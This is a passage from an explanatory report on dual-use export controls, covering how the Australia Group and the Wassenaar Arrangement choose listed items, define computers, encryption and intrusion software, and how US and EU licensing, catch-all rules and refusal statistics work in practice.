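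The Group also keeps a short warning list of organisms that members do not formally control, including the tetanus bacterium. The Group accepts that this bacterium occurs everywhere, but asks for special caution because past weapons programmes acquired it.

### Adding and removing items

The Australia Group publishes four factors that members consider when they add, change or remove an entry:

1. whether anyone has used, made, sought or acquired the item for chemical or biological weapons
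2. whether it has significant potential for such use
3. whether controlling it would hinder the spread, production or use of these weapons
4. whether governments could implement and enforce the control at a reasonable economic and administrative cost

Members revised the factors at their June 2024 meeting, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024). The factors carry no weights, and the Group describes them as neither binding nor complete. They can also conflict. For example, the tetanus bacterium clearly meets the first factor, but it is found in garden soil, so requiring a licence would do very little to restrict access to it.

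Members can also list an item that has no history as a weapon. In 2023 they added neosaxitoxin, a nerve poison, because it is highly toxic and acts much like saxitoxin, which they already controlled. They also added the chemical dipropylamine that year to close a gap left when they listed a batch of precursors in 2020.

Brockmann argues that publishing the factors gives outsiders some idea of what the Group may list next. It helps them much less in understanding a particular decision, because the discussions are confidential. In March 2026, for example, members removed a virus from the list. A comparison with the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2023) shows that it was lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which rodents carry. The current list has only a note that an item was removed and gives no reason. A country that copies the list into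 its own law has to guess whether the danger had been overstated or the control had proved impractical.

### Judging an order and sharing refusals

Once an item is listed, members follow the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). A government should refuse an export if it judges that the item is meant for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Each government makes this decision itself and may use a faster procedure for destinations with an excellent record.

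If a distributor ordered the 500-litre glass-lined reactor and said the customer was a drug company abroad, officials would ask whether the reactor suits the drugs the company makes, and whether the company or the distributor has ever been involved in illegal procurement. They would check for earlier refusals and diversions, and look at the chemical activities of the customer's country and how well it controls its own exports. Where appropriate, the distributor should be able to provide an authenticated certificate naming the importer and the final user.

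Before approving the sale, the exporting government should satisfy itself that the buyer does not intend to re-export the reactor, or that the buyer's government would apply the same guidelines to a re-export. If it can establish neither, it should obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the reactor to a third country without its consent. An approval also covers the minimum know-how that the same customer needs to install, run and repair the reactor, so the exporter does not need a separate approval to send the manual. The controls do not cover information already in the public domain or basic scientific research.

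If the government refuses, it tells the other members. Membership requires a working system for notifying refusals that protects commercial secrets. The rule against undercutting then applies to any "essentially identical" sale, which means a sale of the same chemical or organism, or, in the case of equipment, a sale to the same consignee of items with the same or similar specifications and performance.

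If Italy refuses an export licence for the reactor and the customer turns to a German manufacturer, Germany must consult Italy before granting a licence, unless the Italian refusal has expired or Italy has withdrawn it. Germany may still approve the sale, but only after hearing Italy's reasons.

The rule has several gaps. It does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls, although members are encouraged to share information about those too. If Italy blocks the export of an unlisted stainless steel reactor because it distrusts the buyer, Germany has no duty to consult before selling a similar one to the same buyer. The definition also depends on the consignee, so a buyer who reappears under another name may escape notice unless officials connect the two names. The rule also binds only members, and China, which is outside the Group, produces several kinds of listed equipment, according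 to the United States Government's handbook.

Albania and Montenegro formally adopted the guidelines in 2025 without joining the Group, as Kazakhstan had done, but some provisions, including the undercutting rule, apply only to full participants.

### Toxins on two lists

Ricin comes from the castor bean and saxitoxin from algae that can contaminate shellfish. Both are poisonous chemicals that living things make, so they fit the definitions of both chemical and biological weapons. They are in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention and on the Australia Group's list of pathogens and toxins. None of the other 20 toxins on the Group's list is on the Convention's schedules.

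When both sets of rules apply, exporters must follow the stricter one. American exporters need a licence to send ricin or saxitoxin anywhere, even to close allies such as Britain and Canada. Neosaxitoxin has effects similar to saxitoxin's but is on no schedule, so it falls under a more lenient American rule that exempts shipments to other members of the Group, and nobody has to notify the OPCW of a transfer.

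American export rules exempt certain medical diagnostic and food-testing kits that contain listed toxins, unless the toxin is ricin or saxitoxin. A food-safety laboratory could reasonably complain that kits containing saxitoxin face such different paperwork from kits containing a similar shellfish poison.

Double coverage of toxins mostly takes extra time and money, although the seemingly arbitrary results of the border between chemistry and biology appear to count against partitioned governance. It would be more dangerous if each side left a toxin to the other, but the underlying bans prevent that fairly well. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins, and the general-purpose criterion applies to them whether or not a schedule names them.

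The division does more harm to inspection. OPCW inspectors can visit a declared ricin facility because ricin is in Schedule 1. Botulinum neurotoxin is far more poisonous but is not on any schedule, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. How closely anyone watches a toxin therefore depends partly on whether negotiators placed it on the chemical or the biological side decades ago, not just on how dangerous it is.

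The Australia Group can handle such items more easily because the same governments keep all five lists. In 2005 it still kept separate lists for biological agents and animal pathogens, although many diseases infect both people and animals (Australia Group, 2005). Members later merged the two lists (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions*, 2015).

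In 2024 members also agreed to control automated peptide synthesisers, machines that assemble short proteins chemically and might one day make some biological toxins without using an organism. They are on the biological equipment list, with a note that refers readers to the chemical list for other reactors. Neither weapons treaty has an equipment list.

Exporters may hardly notice the borders between these lists, because governments usually combine the lists in national law. The *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), for instance, marks entries with a letter for their source: A for the Australia Group, C for the Convention and W for Wassenaar. The borders matter more to the governments that write the rules. An item that involves both chemistry and biology needs agreement only within the Australia Group, but one that involves both biology and electronics might also need agreement in Wassenaar,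 where Russia has a vote.

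## How the Wassenaar Arrangement defines controlled technology, and where its wording went wrong

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers some items that are hard to define by physical measurements. A customs officer can measure a chemical reactor's volume and look up the metal it is made of, but a computer's speed depends on how one counts, and software has no physical size or weight. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind cooperation on export controls: that governments know whom to aim the controls at, can control the movement of technology across borders, and can define the items. Wassenaar has had serious trouble with the third, most publicly over encryption and hacking tools.

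### Two lists and two subsets

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has more than 240 pages, of which the munitions list takes up only about 30. Its 22 headings cover items such as tanks, warships, ammunition and lasers specially designed to blind people. Many entries depend on whether an item is designed for military use. A ferry, for example, counts as a munition only if it is specially designed for that purpose.

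The dual-use list is much longer because it has to separate military from civilian versions of similar products. Each of its nine categories can include finished equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and "technology", meaning know-how such as drawings and instructions. The aerospace category, for instance, covers certain engines, the moulds for casting their blades, and software that controls the casting.

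| Category | Example of a listed item | On the Very Sensitive List? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Special materials | Materials that absorb radar waves | Some items |
| 2. Materials processing | Very precise machine tools | None |
| 3. Electronics | Powerful microwave amplifier chips | None |
| 4. Computers | Computers hardened against radiation | None |
| 5. Telecommunications | Equipment that jams mobile phones | Some items |
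| 5. Information security | Encryption products | None |
| 6. Sensors and lasers | Underwater microphones towed by ships | Some items |
| 7. Navigation and avionics | Accurate gyroscopes | Some items |
| 8. Marine | Unmanned submersibles | Some items |
| 9. Aerospace and propulsion | Scramjet engines | Some items |

The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) requires members to control everything on its dual-use and munitions lists. The Sensitive List and the smaller Very Sensitive List identify the dual-use items that matter most to advanced weapons, and members watch and report on those exports more closely. An American summary, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, describes a US commitment to share as much information as possible about its exports to non-members. The UK Government marks the Sensitive and Very Sensitive entries WS and WVS in its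 own list.

The Sensitive List often covers the same products as the dual-use list, but with a higher performance threshold. For example, a wide-band microwave amplifier chip working at 2.8 GHz is on the dual-use list if its output exceeds 75 watts, and on the Sensitive List if it exceeds 300 watts.

The text can divide one product finely, as it does with body armour. Armour made to military standards is a munition. Soft armour made to other standards is a dual-use item, and so are hard plates up to a specified level of protection. A vest that protects only against knives is on neither list. A journalist who flies abroad with a dual-use vest for personal protection doesn't need a licence for it.

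### Choosing what to list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) include the official criteria for selecting dual-use items. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members should also consider:

1. whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement
2. whether governments can effectively control its export
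3. whether members can specify it clearly and objectively
4. whether another regime already controls it

Precise machine tools meet the third criterion, clear definition, well. The Sensitive List includes software and know-how for making certain tools that return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres, and two laboratories using the same test should get similar results. The tools meet the first criterion less well if a non-member such as China can make tools of the same quality. The criteria have no weights, so members must decide for themselves how much a clear definition matters when buyers can get the tools from non-members.

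The fourth criterion is not absolute either. Wassenaar lists detectors for chemical warfare agents, even though the Australia Group lists toxic gas monitors that can do a similar job. An army that plans to use chemical weapons needs detectors to protect its own troops, so both groups have a reason to control them.

Members also use the criteria to remove items from the list. In December 2025 they removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They published the new list on 5 December, the day after the meeting ended (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025). Every change needs consensus, and the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes in 2024.

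Members are supposed to use the criteria to decide what to control, but they can still word the controls badly. Encryption had spread so widely by the late 1990s that it arguably failed the first two criteria, yet members kept it on the list.

### What stays free

Two general notes at the front of the dual-use list exempt most science and ordinary software from licensing. Like the Australia Group's rules, the note on technology exempts public-domain know-how, basic scientific research and the minimum know-how a customer needs to run a licensed item. It also exempts the minimum information needed to run an unlisted item or apply for a patent.

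"In the public domain" means available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction, so a copyrighted textbook qualifies. "Basic scientific research" is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than to achieve a specific practical aim. A physicist's study of why certain alloys resist heat would probably qualify, but an engineer's use of the same equipment to develop a better turbine blade probably would not. The engineer would then need a licence to email any listed know-how to a colleague abroad before publishing it.

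The note on software exempts programs in the public domain and programs that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier. The second exemption covers most commercial software but explicitly excludes information security, which has its own rules.

Outside these exemptions, the word "required" limits the controls on know-how to the portion of a technology that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. For example, the aerospace category covers technology required for making certain cooling holes in jet engine parts that use other listed technology. One version of the entry applies to holes with a cross-section below 0.45 square millimetres, an angle of 25 degrees or less to the surface, and a "hole shape ratio" above 4.52. The ratio is the hole's length divided by the square root of its cross-section. A hole 3 millimetres long with a cross-section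 of 0.36 square millimetres has a ratio of 3 / 0.6 = 5, so it qualifies if its angle is 25 degrees or less.

Instructions that specifically make it possible to drill a small, angled hole are required technology for that hole, but a general manual on laser drilling is not, because it would be just as useful for drilling a larger one. The instructions stay controlled even when a company wants to use them on an unlisted product, which prevents an exporter from avoiding controls on military know-how by using it in a civilian machine.

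The Wassenaar control list puts its defined terms in quotation marks and gives all other words their dictionary meaning unless an individual entry defines them. It uses "specially designed" throughout without quotation marks, so each government has to decide what the phrase means. Suppose a company designs a bracket for a listed sonar and later sells the identical bracket for fishing boats. One official might call it specially designed because of its original purpose, while another might call it an ordinary bracket because fishing boats also use it.

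The United States wrote its own definition in 2013. It covers parts made for use in a listed item but exempts some of them, including ordinary screws and parts equivalent to those in an unlisted product already in production. Under it, the bracket could well be exempt. The American definition does not bind other members, so the same part can need a licence in one member country and not in another.

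The phrase is vague but hard to replace. Controlling every component of a listed item would include its screws and cables, and naming the controlled components one by one would take thousands of pages. Members sometimes use a number where they can. In the computer category, a computer inside a larger machine generally takes that machine's status if the machine needs it to work and it is not the "principal element", defined as more than 35 per cent of the total value. A €300,000 computer inside a €1 million medical scanner is therefore treated as part of the scanner, but a €400,000 one needs its own assessment. The Australia Group has a similar rule but lets officials judge what share is too large.

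### How fast is a computer?

Members control digital computers by a measure called adjusted peak performance, or APP. It estimates how many arithmetic operations a computer can perform per second on numbers 64 bits long, the precision that many scientific simulations need. For each processor, one multiplies the number of such operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. One then multiplies the result by a weight, W, and adds up the processors:

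APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other processor. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT).

A hypothetical server has two ordinary processors and eight accelerators, which are chips built for heavy calculation. None of them meets the list's definition of a vector processor, and all of them share memory through hardware.

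| Part | 64-bit operations per cycle, each | Cycles per second | Total R | Weight | APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ordinary processors | 1,024 | 2.5 billion | 5.12 | 0.3 | 1.5 WT |
| 8 accelerators | 20,000 | 2 billion | 320 | 0.3 | 96 WT |
| Whole server | | | 325.12 | | 97.5 WT |

The 2022 list sets the limit at 70 weighted teraflops (WT), and the chair announced no change to it in the December 2025 statement. The server is therefore a listed item. If the company ships it with four accelerators, its adjusted peak performance falls to 49.5 WT, which is below the limit.

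The formula replaced an older measure, composite theoretical performance, which counted millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the American limit was 260 MTOPS until 1998, then 2,000, and officials raised it several more times. The old measure counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could do very quickly because they were built to handle sound and video. This could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The measure also rated a cluster of cheap processors as equal to a specially built vector supercomputer, although the supercomputer was often far better at military calculations.

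American officials considered simply counting processors, or including the speed of a machine's memory and internal connections. They rejected such ideas because the measures were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to reveal more trade secrets. Wassenaar's members adopted APP in December 2005. Its weights of 0.9 and 0.3 only roughly reflect how the two types of machine performed on real tasks, so APP loses some accuracy, but an exporter can calculate it from a data sheet.

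The first limit was 0.75 WT. The two ordinary processors in the invented server would exceed it twice over, even without accelerators. Members have since raised the limit to 29 WT and then 70 WT. It rose 93-fold from 2006 to 2022, doubling about every two and a half years. The limit for software and know-how to develop or produce computers rose even faster, from 0.04 WT to 24 WT. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department cites six legal notices between 2006 and 2023 for the entry that contains the main limit.

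These increases are sensible as trade policy, but a 10 WT computer is no less useful for designing weapons than it was in 2006, because a simulation that needed one then still needs about the same amount of arithmetic. Members raised the limit because such machines had become too common to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave much the same reason for the original 0.75 WT limit, noting that Chinese clusters of off-the-shelf computers already ranked among the world's fastest. The computer entry can at best delay access to the newest machines for a few years.

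Buyers can avoid even this delay because the formula doesn't combine the performance of computers joined by an ordinary network or by software. A buyer could order 100 of the four-accelerator servers and link them in a data centre, for a combined 4,950 WT, without buying a listed computer. A separate entry covers some fast connecting equipment, but it exempts many ordinary network components. Closing the gap would be difficult, since any office network is also a group of linked computers.

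The most outdated choice is to count only 64-bit arithmetic. It made sense when the main worry was physics simulation, but AI systems mostly use shorter numbers. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. Governments have had to write different thresholds for AI chips. The European Union added some advanced computing chips to its list in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

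### Encryption

Wassenaar's encryption entry, like the American rules on Netscape's browser, was meant to deny adversaries secure communications. Its text, inherited from the Cold War, covered almost any product that used digital encryption to keep information secret. That was tolerable when the customers were mainly armies, diplomats and banks, but by the mid-1990s it also covered web browsers, mobile phones and office software. The old general exemption for retail software formally covered many of these products, but several governments, including the American one, refused to apply it to encryption.

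Members rewrote the encryption entry in December 1998. They removed controls on products with symmetric keys (where the same key locks and unlocks a message) of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products of up to 64 bits. The concession was modest, because five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, had found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Members also stopped applying the general retail exemption to encryption, which made the rules stricter for some strong products.

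Members made the larger change in December 2000, when they dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products. The resulting rule, the Cryptography Note, is still in the list. It exempts a product of any key length if the public can buy it without restriction, if the user can't easily change how it encrypts, and if the user can install it without substantial help from the supplier. The exporter must also be able to give the authorities details on request.

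The Wassenaar Arrangement has an exemption for mass-market encryption products. A messaging app from an online store clearly qualifies, while an encryption system that a supplier builds to order for one government ministry clearly does not. In less clear cases, the product must potentially interest a wide range of people and businesses, and buyers must be able to find out its price and main functions without consulting the supplier. Officials may also consider its usual customers, its price and the skill needed to use it.

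Unlike the threshold for computers, the 56-bit threshold for encryption has never changed. An ordinary phone today uses keys of 128 or 256 bits, far above the threshold, and avoids control only through exemptions. Members have added many exemptions over the years, including ones for bank cards, payment terminals, cordless telephones with a range under 400 metres, and household devices that encrypt only their own sensor readings. The general software note exempts published source code. The encryption entry and its exceptions fill about eight pages, more than the whole computer category.

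By exempting products according to how companies sell them, members kept control of specialised systems while letting the public have equally strong encryption. Raising the key-length limit to 256 bits instead would have freed every military-grade system along with phones. It is doubtful that this control achieves much, since an army can build its own system from published code.

The drawback is that companies must prove they fit an exemption, and officials must keep writing new ones. When members extended the entry to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, they described it by the type of mathematics and gave no key length. They also named particular methods as examples, and a list that does this can easily include methods that are broken or widely available. Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation was still in the December 2022 text, although two mathematicians had shown that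 summer how to break it in about an hour on a single processor core. Another example, Kyber, is the basis of a standard that ordinary web browsers now use.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members tried to control the newer trade in software that could secretly take over a phone or computer. European companies had sold such software to governments, and activists had found it on the devices of dissidents and journalists. The drafters wanted a licensing officer to review such sales beforehand.

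The Wassenaar Arrangement defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and several other standard tools.

The drafters listed the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list so that a traveller with an infected phone would not need an export licence, but they gave much less thought to professional security researchers.

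A researcher in Berlin might find a flaw in an American company's program. To convince the company that the flaw is real, she writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control, and explains how it gets past the program's defences. Her explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to America is an export. It isn't in the public domain, because she is keeping it secret until the company fixes the flaw, and it isn't basic research, because it has a practical aim.

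The public-domain exemption would apply if a researcher posted everything about a flaw on the internet. The text therefore made it legally easier to tell everyone about the flaw, including criminals, than to warn the company that could repair it. A licence to warn the company could take weeks, while the flaw remained open. Large companies faced the same problem internally, because their security teams discuss new flaws across several countries every day.

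The trouble became obvious when the United States proposed its own version in May 2015. Most of the more than 200 public comments it received were critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate new flaws to manufacturers, because moving the results out of Japan was legally difficult. The American government dropped its proposal and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

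Members agreed the main revisions in December 2017:

- The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", meaning the work of reporting or analysing a flaw with those responsible for fixing it.
- They also don't apply to "cyber incident response", in which people exchange necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it.
- The entry covers products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the broader wording about operating it or communicating with it.
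- Software that only delivers authorised updates is exempt, since an update also sends new instructions to somebody's device.

The researcher in Berlin can now send her report without a licence, though her government keeps the right to check that she was disclosing a vulnerability. Changes to the lists can take effect on different dates in different member states, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, and in this case the dates were years apart. The European Union had put the 2013 wording into its law by the end of 2014. The United States did not issue its rule until October 2021, using the revised wording and adding further exceptions of its own.

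The revision fixed the worst problem but left the definition ambiguous. The exemptions cover only know-how, so a commercial tool that generates exploits for testing a client's defences can still need a licence. They also depend on who receives the information. Two researchers in different countries who privately compare notes about a new technique, before there is a company to notify, may still be exporting listed technology. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so the definition has no technical parameter that could separate these researchers from a spyware company. The differences are whether the system's owner has given permission and the purpose of the work, and an export list is badly suited to measuring either.

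The entry also has a limited effect on the trade it was meant to restrict. Governments must consider a sale, but they can still approve it. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, probably the best-known spyware of this kind. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar, and its defence ministry licensed exports of Pegasus under Israeli law.

Members made nearly the opposite mistake in another 2013 entry, for equipment that monitors internet traffic on a national scale, by defining it too narrowly. The entry covers a system only if it analyses the content of traffic on a very large network, extracts and indexes messages and other data, searches them by personal details such as a name or email address, and maps a person's relationships. It doesn't cover a system that does everything except map relationships, or one specially designed for marketing.

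## What a listing does to trade

A company that wants to export a listed item usually has to ask its government for permission, and the government usually agrees. For most exporters, a listing therefore means paperwork and delay, not a ban. The lists also prevent some sales that officials never hear about, because companies turn down orders they expect to cause trouble.

### From order to inspection

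Suppose a company in Ohio receives an order from a drug maker in Vietnam for a 500-litre glass-lined reactor, which is on the Australia Group's equipment list. The company first classifies the reactor by finding the entry on the American control list that describes it. Companies normally do this themselves. They can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official ruling, but according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, an answer took 201 days on average, compared with 38 days for a licence application. Goods that match no entry are classified as EAR99 and need a licence only for certain buyers, uses or destinations.

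Whether the reactor needs a licence depends on both what it is and where it is going. Normally the company could send it to Germany, a member of the Australia Group, without a licence, but would need one for Vietnam, which is not a member. The company also checks the buyer against the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people who generally can't receive American goods without a licence. By late 2023 the list had more than 2,600 entries in 92 countries.

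The company then applies to BIS, which has nine days to review the application and refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approving it, refusing it or returning it without a decision. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials from those three departments and Commerce, BIS's parent department. It can then go to a more senior committee. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting delays such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed 37,943 applications. The first committee reviewed 614 cases and the second reviewed 45.

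The officials know a lot about the reactor, because the company has described it, but they may know little about the buyer. A BIS unit collects intelligence and other records on foreign parties, and in fiscal 2023 it provided information on 629 applications, fewer than 2 per cent of the total. Other departments can't always find what BIS has. In GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, Energy officials said they were sometimes unaware that a report on a buyer existed. Some officials had recommended refusal just to start the dispute procedure, in which everyone receives the information. Officials may therefore have started some of the 614 cases more to see the files than to stop the sale.

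An approved licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on moving the reactor to another site. Defense officials told the auditors that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting Defense. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. There may be other cases, because the Defense officials came across these while looking up precedents for new applications.

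When the reactor ships, the company declares the licence to customs officers, who can hold the cargo. An American official may later visit the factory in Vietnam. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 such end-use checks in 73 countries, 1,786 after shipment and 54 before the licensing decision. The official can confirm that the reactor is there and that the factory is making medicine that day, but not what it will make next year. A bad result after shipment comes too late to stop that export, though it can count against the buyer's next order.

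Many unfavourable findings from export checks are inconclusive. The State Department runs separate checks on arms exports, and *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists the main reasons for unfavourable findings in fiscal 2024. Somebody refused to cooperate in 32 cases, while officials found an unauthorised re-export or transfer in only four.

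Exporters in the European Union apply to their national authorities, which all use a common list of more than 1,800 items. The 27 governments together had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff administering the controls in 2024. The United States had 217 funded licensing positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023.

### Licences that cover many sales

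Governments could not review every sale of a listed item in this way, so they allow low-risk trade under general licences. A general licence is a standing permission that any qualifying company can use for specified items and destinations. The most important European one, EU001, covers exports of most listed items to ten countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Under it, an Italian company can normally ship a listed pump to a Canadian customer without waiting for approval. The company must notify its government within 30 days of first using the licence, or beforehand if its country requires that.

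A global licence covers repeated sales by one company, often of several items to several countries. The company must first submit an internal compliance programme, which sets out how it screens its own customers. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows how much trade each type of licence covered in 2024:

| Licence | Who may use it | Authorisations and notifications | Authorised value |
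|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One exporter, for one buyer | 18,549 | €24 billion |
| Global | One exporter, often for several destinations | Under 2,200 | €36.5 billion |
| EU general | Any qualifying exporter in the EU | 89,388 | €9 billion |
| National general | Any qualifying exporter in one country | 23,406 | €1 billion |

Individual licences accounted for only 31 per cent of the authorised value. For the rest, governments mostly trust companies to classify their goods and check their customers correctly, then look for mistakes afterwards. European authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits in 2024. Relying on later checks is probably a sensible use of a few hundred officials, but a dishonest company could ship under a general licence long before anyone examined its records.

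### Catch-all controls in practice

Catch-all controls apply to unlisted items based on what the exporter or the government knows about the buyer. In EU law, they cover items that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported arms. A company needs a licence if the authorities inform it that an item may be intended for one of these uses. If the company already knows of such a use, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

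Member states may also set a lower threshold than awareness. Czech law requires a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Suppose a trading company orders an ordinary, unlisted stainless steel reactor, turns down the usual offer of installation and training, and won't name the final user. The seller has also heard a rumour that the company supplies a weapons laboratory. A Czech seller would probably have to apply for a licence. A seller in a country without the stricter rule could argue that a rumour did not make it aware of a forbidden use.

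American rules depend on "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts. Without the second part, sellers would be safest asking no questions. The duty can extend far down a supply chain. BIS (2024) gives the example of a company that knows a foreign customer will use its test equipment to make products for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company on the Entity List. The company needs a licence even if Huawei never receives the equipment.

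BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular item or customer now requires a licence. In fiscal 2023 it sent its first "red flag" letters to alert American companies to the risk of diversion. Such letters depend on intelligence, and officials may hesitate to send one if it could reveal how they learned about the buyer. A letter to one company also doesn't warn its competitors, so the buyer can try another supplier.

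An intelligence service may know that a trading company works for a weapons programme but not that it has just ordered a reactor, while the seller knows about the order but has no reason to distrust the customer. A catch-all works best when an honest seller reports an odd request and an official can match it with what the government already knows. It works badly against a seller who knowingly helps the weapons programme, because nothing on the customs form identifies the item as controlled.

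These rules affect a fair amount of trade. In 2024, "other/non-listed items" accounted for €3.2 billion of individual EU authorisations, about 9 per cent by value. That figure includes only sales that somebody brought to the authorities.

### How much trade the lists touch

EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, equal to 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world. They refused 487 exports worth €0.2 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of all goods exports. The authorised value was €38.5 billion in 2021 and €57.3 billion in 2022 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has since changed how it collects the data, so some of the increase may come from fuller reporting.

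American companies shipped $8.5 billion of goods (0.4 per cent of US exports) under BIS licences in fiscal 2023 and another $18.2 billion (0.9 per cent) under licence exceptions, which work much like general licences. The total of 1.3 per cent is less than half the European share, but the two aren't directly comparable because the American figures cover goods that left the country, while the European ones cover what governments authorised, and global licences often contain estimated or open-ended values.

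Companies can ship far less than their licences authorise. In fiscal 2022 they asked BIS to license exports and re-exports worth $335.9 billion, about 40 times what they shipped under licence the following year. Some of those applications failed, and some covered trade between foreign countries, which US export statistics leave out. Even so, the value on a licence is better read as the most a company may ship than as the amount it will ship.

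On either measure, at least 97 per cent of exports by value need no dual-use licence of any kind. This is good evidence that governments can maintain long control lists without restricting most trade. But the burden falls mainly on a few industries, and the totals exclude sales that companies never attempted.

### What a low refusal rate can show

In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85 per cent of the applications it processed, returned 13 per cent without action and denied 2 per cent. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why it is unsafe to conclude from such figures that officials approve nearly everything, as critics of American policy towards China often do.

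Companies rarely spend months on a licence application they expect officials to refuse, so many doubtful sales never reach an official. Suppose two countries each receive 1,000 applications and refuse five. In the first, exporters received 100 doubtful orders and turned down 90. They applied for licences for the other ten, and officials refused five, so five doubtful sales went ahead. In the second, exporters also received 100 doubtful orders but applied for licences for all of them, and officials approved 95. Both countries have a refusal rate of 0.5 per cent, but 19 times as many doubtful sales went ahead in the second.

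The approval rate also depends on whether returned applications are counted. BIS returns an application when, for instance, the company hasn't supplied enough information, and the sale can't go ahead under a returned application. For exports to China from 2018 to 2022, the approval rate averaged 92 per cent without returned applications and 73 per cent with them. The rate can also differ when measured by value. In 2021 BIS decided on applications worth nearly $560 billion involving Chinese parties on the Entity List, and denied, revoked or returned more than $337 billion of them, about 60 per cent.

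Europe's refusal rate depends just as much on how it is calculated. The 487 refusals in 2024 were 0.4 per cent of all decisions and notifications, or about 2.6 per cent when compared with individual licences alone. The second figure is fairer because nobody applies case by case under a general licence. In Britain, officials refused 5 per cent of standard licences in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade (2025), but that figure includes military goods.

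The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) judged that licensing officers had adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* recounts that the Office's staff examined 76 of 17,801 approvals and found none that broke the regulations. If they picked the 76 at random, the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 4 per cent, or nearly 700 licences. It also does not show what buyers did with the goods.

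A government can change how it decides licence applications without changing the list. BIS reports, in a document openly hostile to the previous administration, that President Biden's officials granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, or about 44 a month over four years. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, fewer than two a month.

Refusal rates are low, so a licence requirement usually doesn't stop applicants from exporting, but the rates can't show whether the right sales were stopped.

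### Evidence on lost trade and on weapons

The average American application for an export licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal 2023. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed export compliance managers through three technology industry associations between January and March 2026 and received 31 substantive responses. Of those who answered each question, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 per cent said they had lost business because of delays.

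Both sets of figures could be right. If four in five applications took 30 days and the rest took 190, the average would be 62. The respondents were mostly large semiconductor companies, many of which sell to China, so they probably submit an unusual number of difficult applications. Companies with bad experiences also had more reason to respond. The survey is decent evidence that some exporters face severe delays, but it can't be used to estimate the trade lost across the economy.

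Licensing can also change what companies sell and who makes the sale. In the CSIS survey, 20 per cent of respondents were restructuring their businesses to avoid certain listed items, and 88 per cent said that foreign competitors make comparable products. If a buyer turns to a competitor whose government doesn't control the item, the American company loses the sale and the buyer gets the item anyway.

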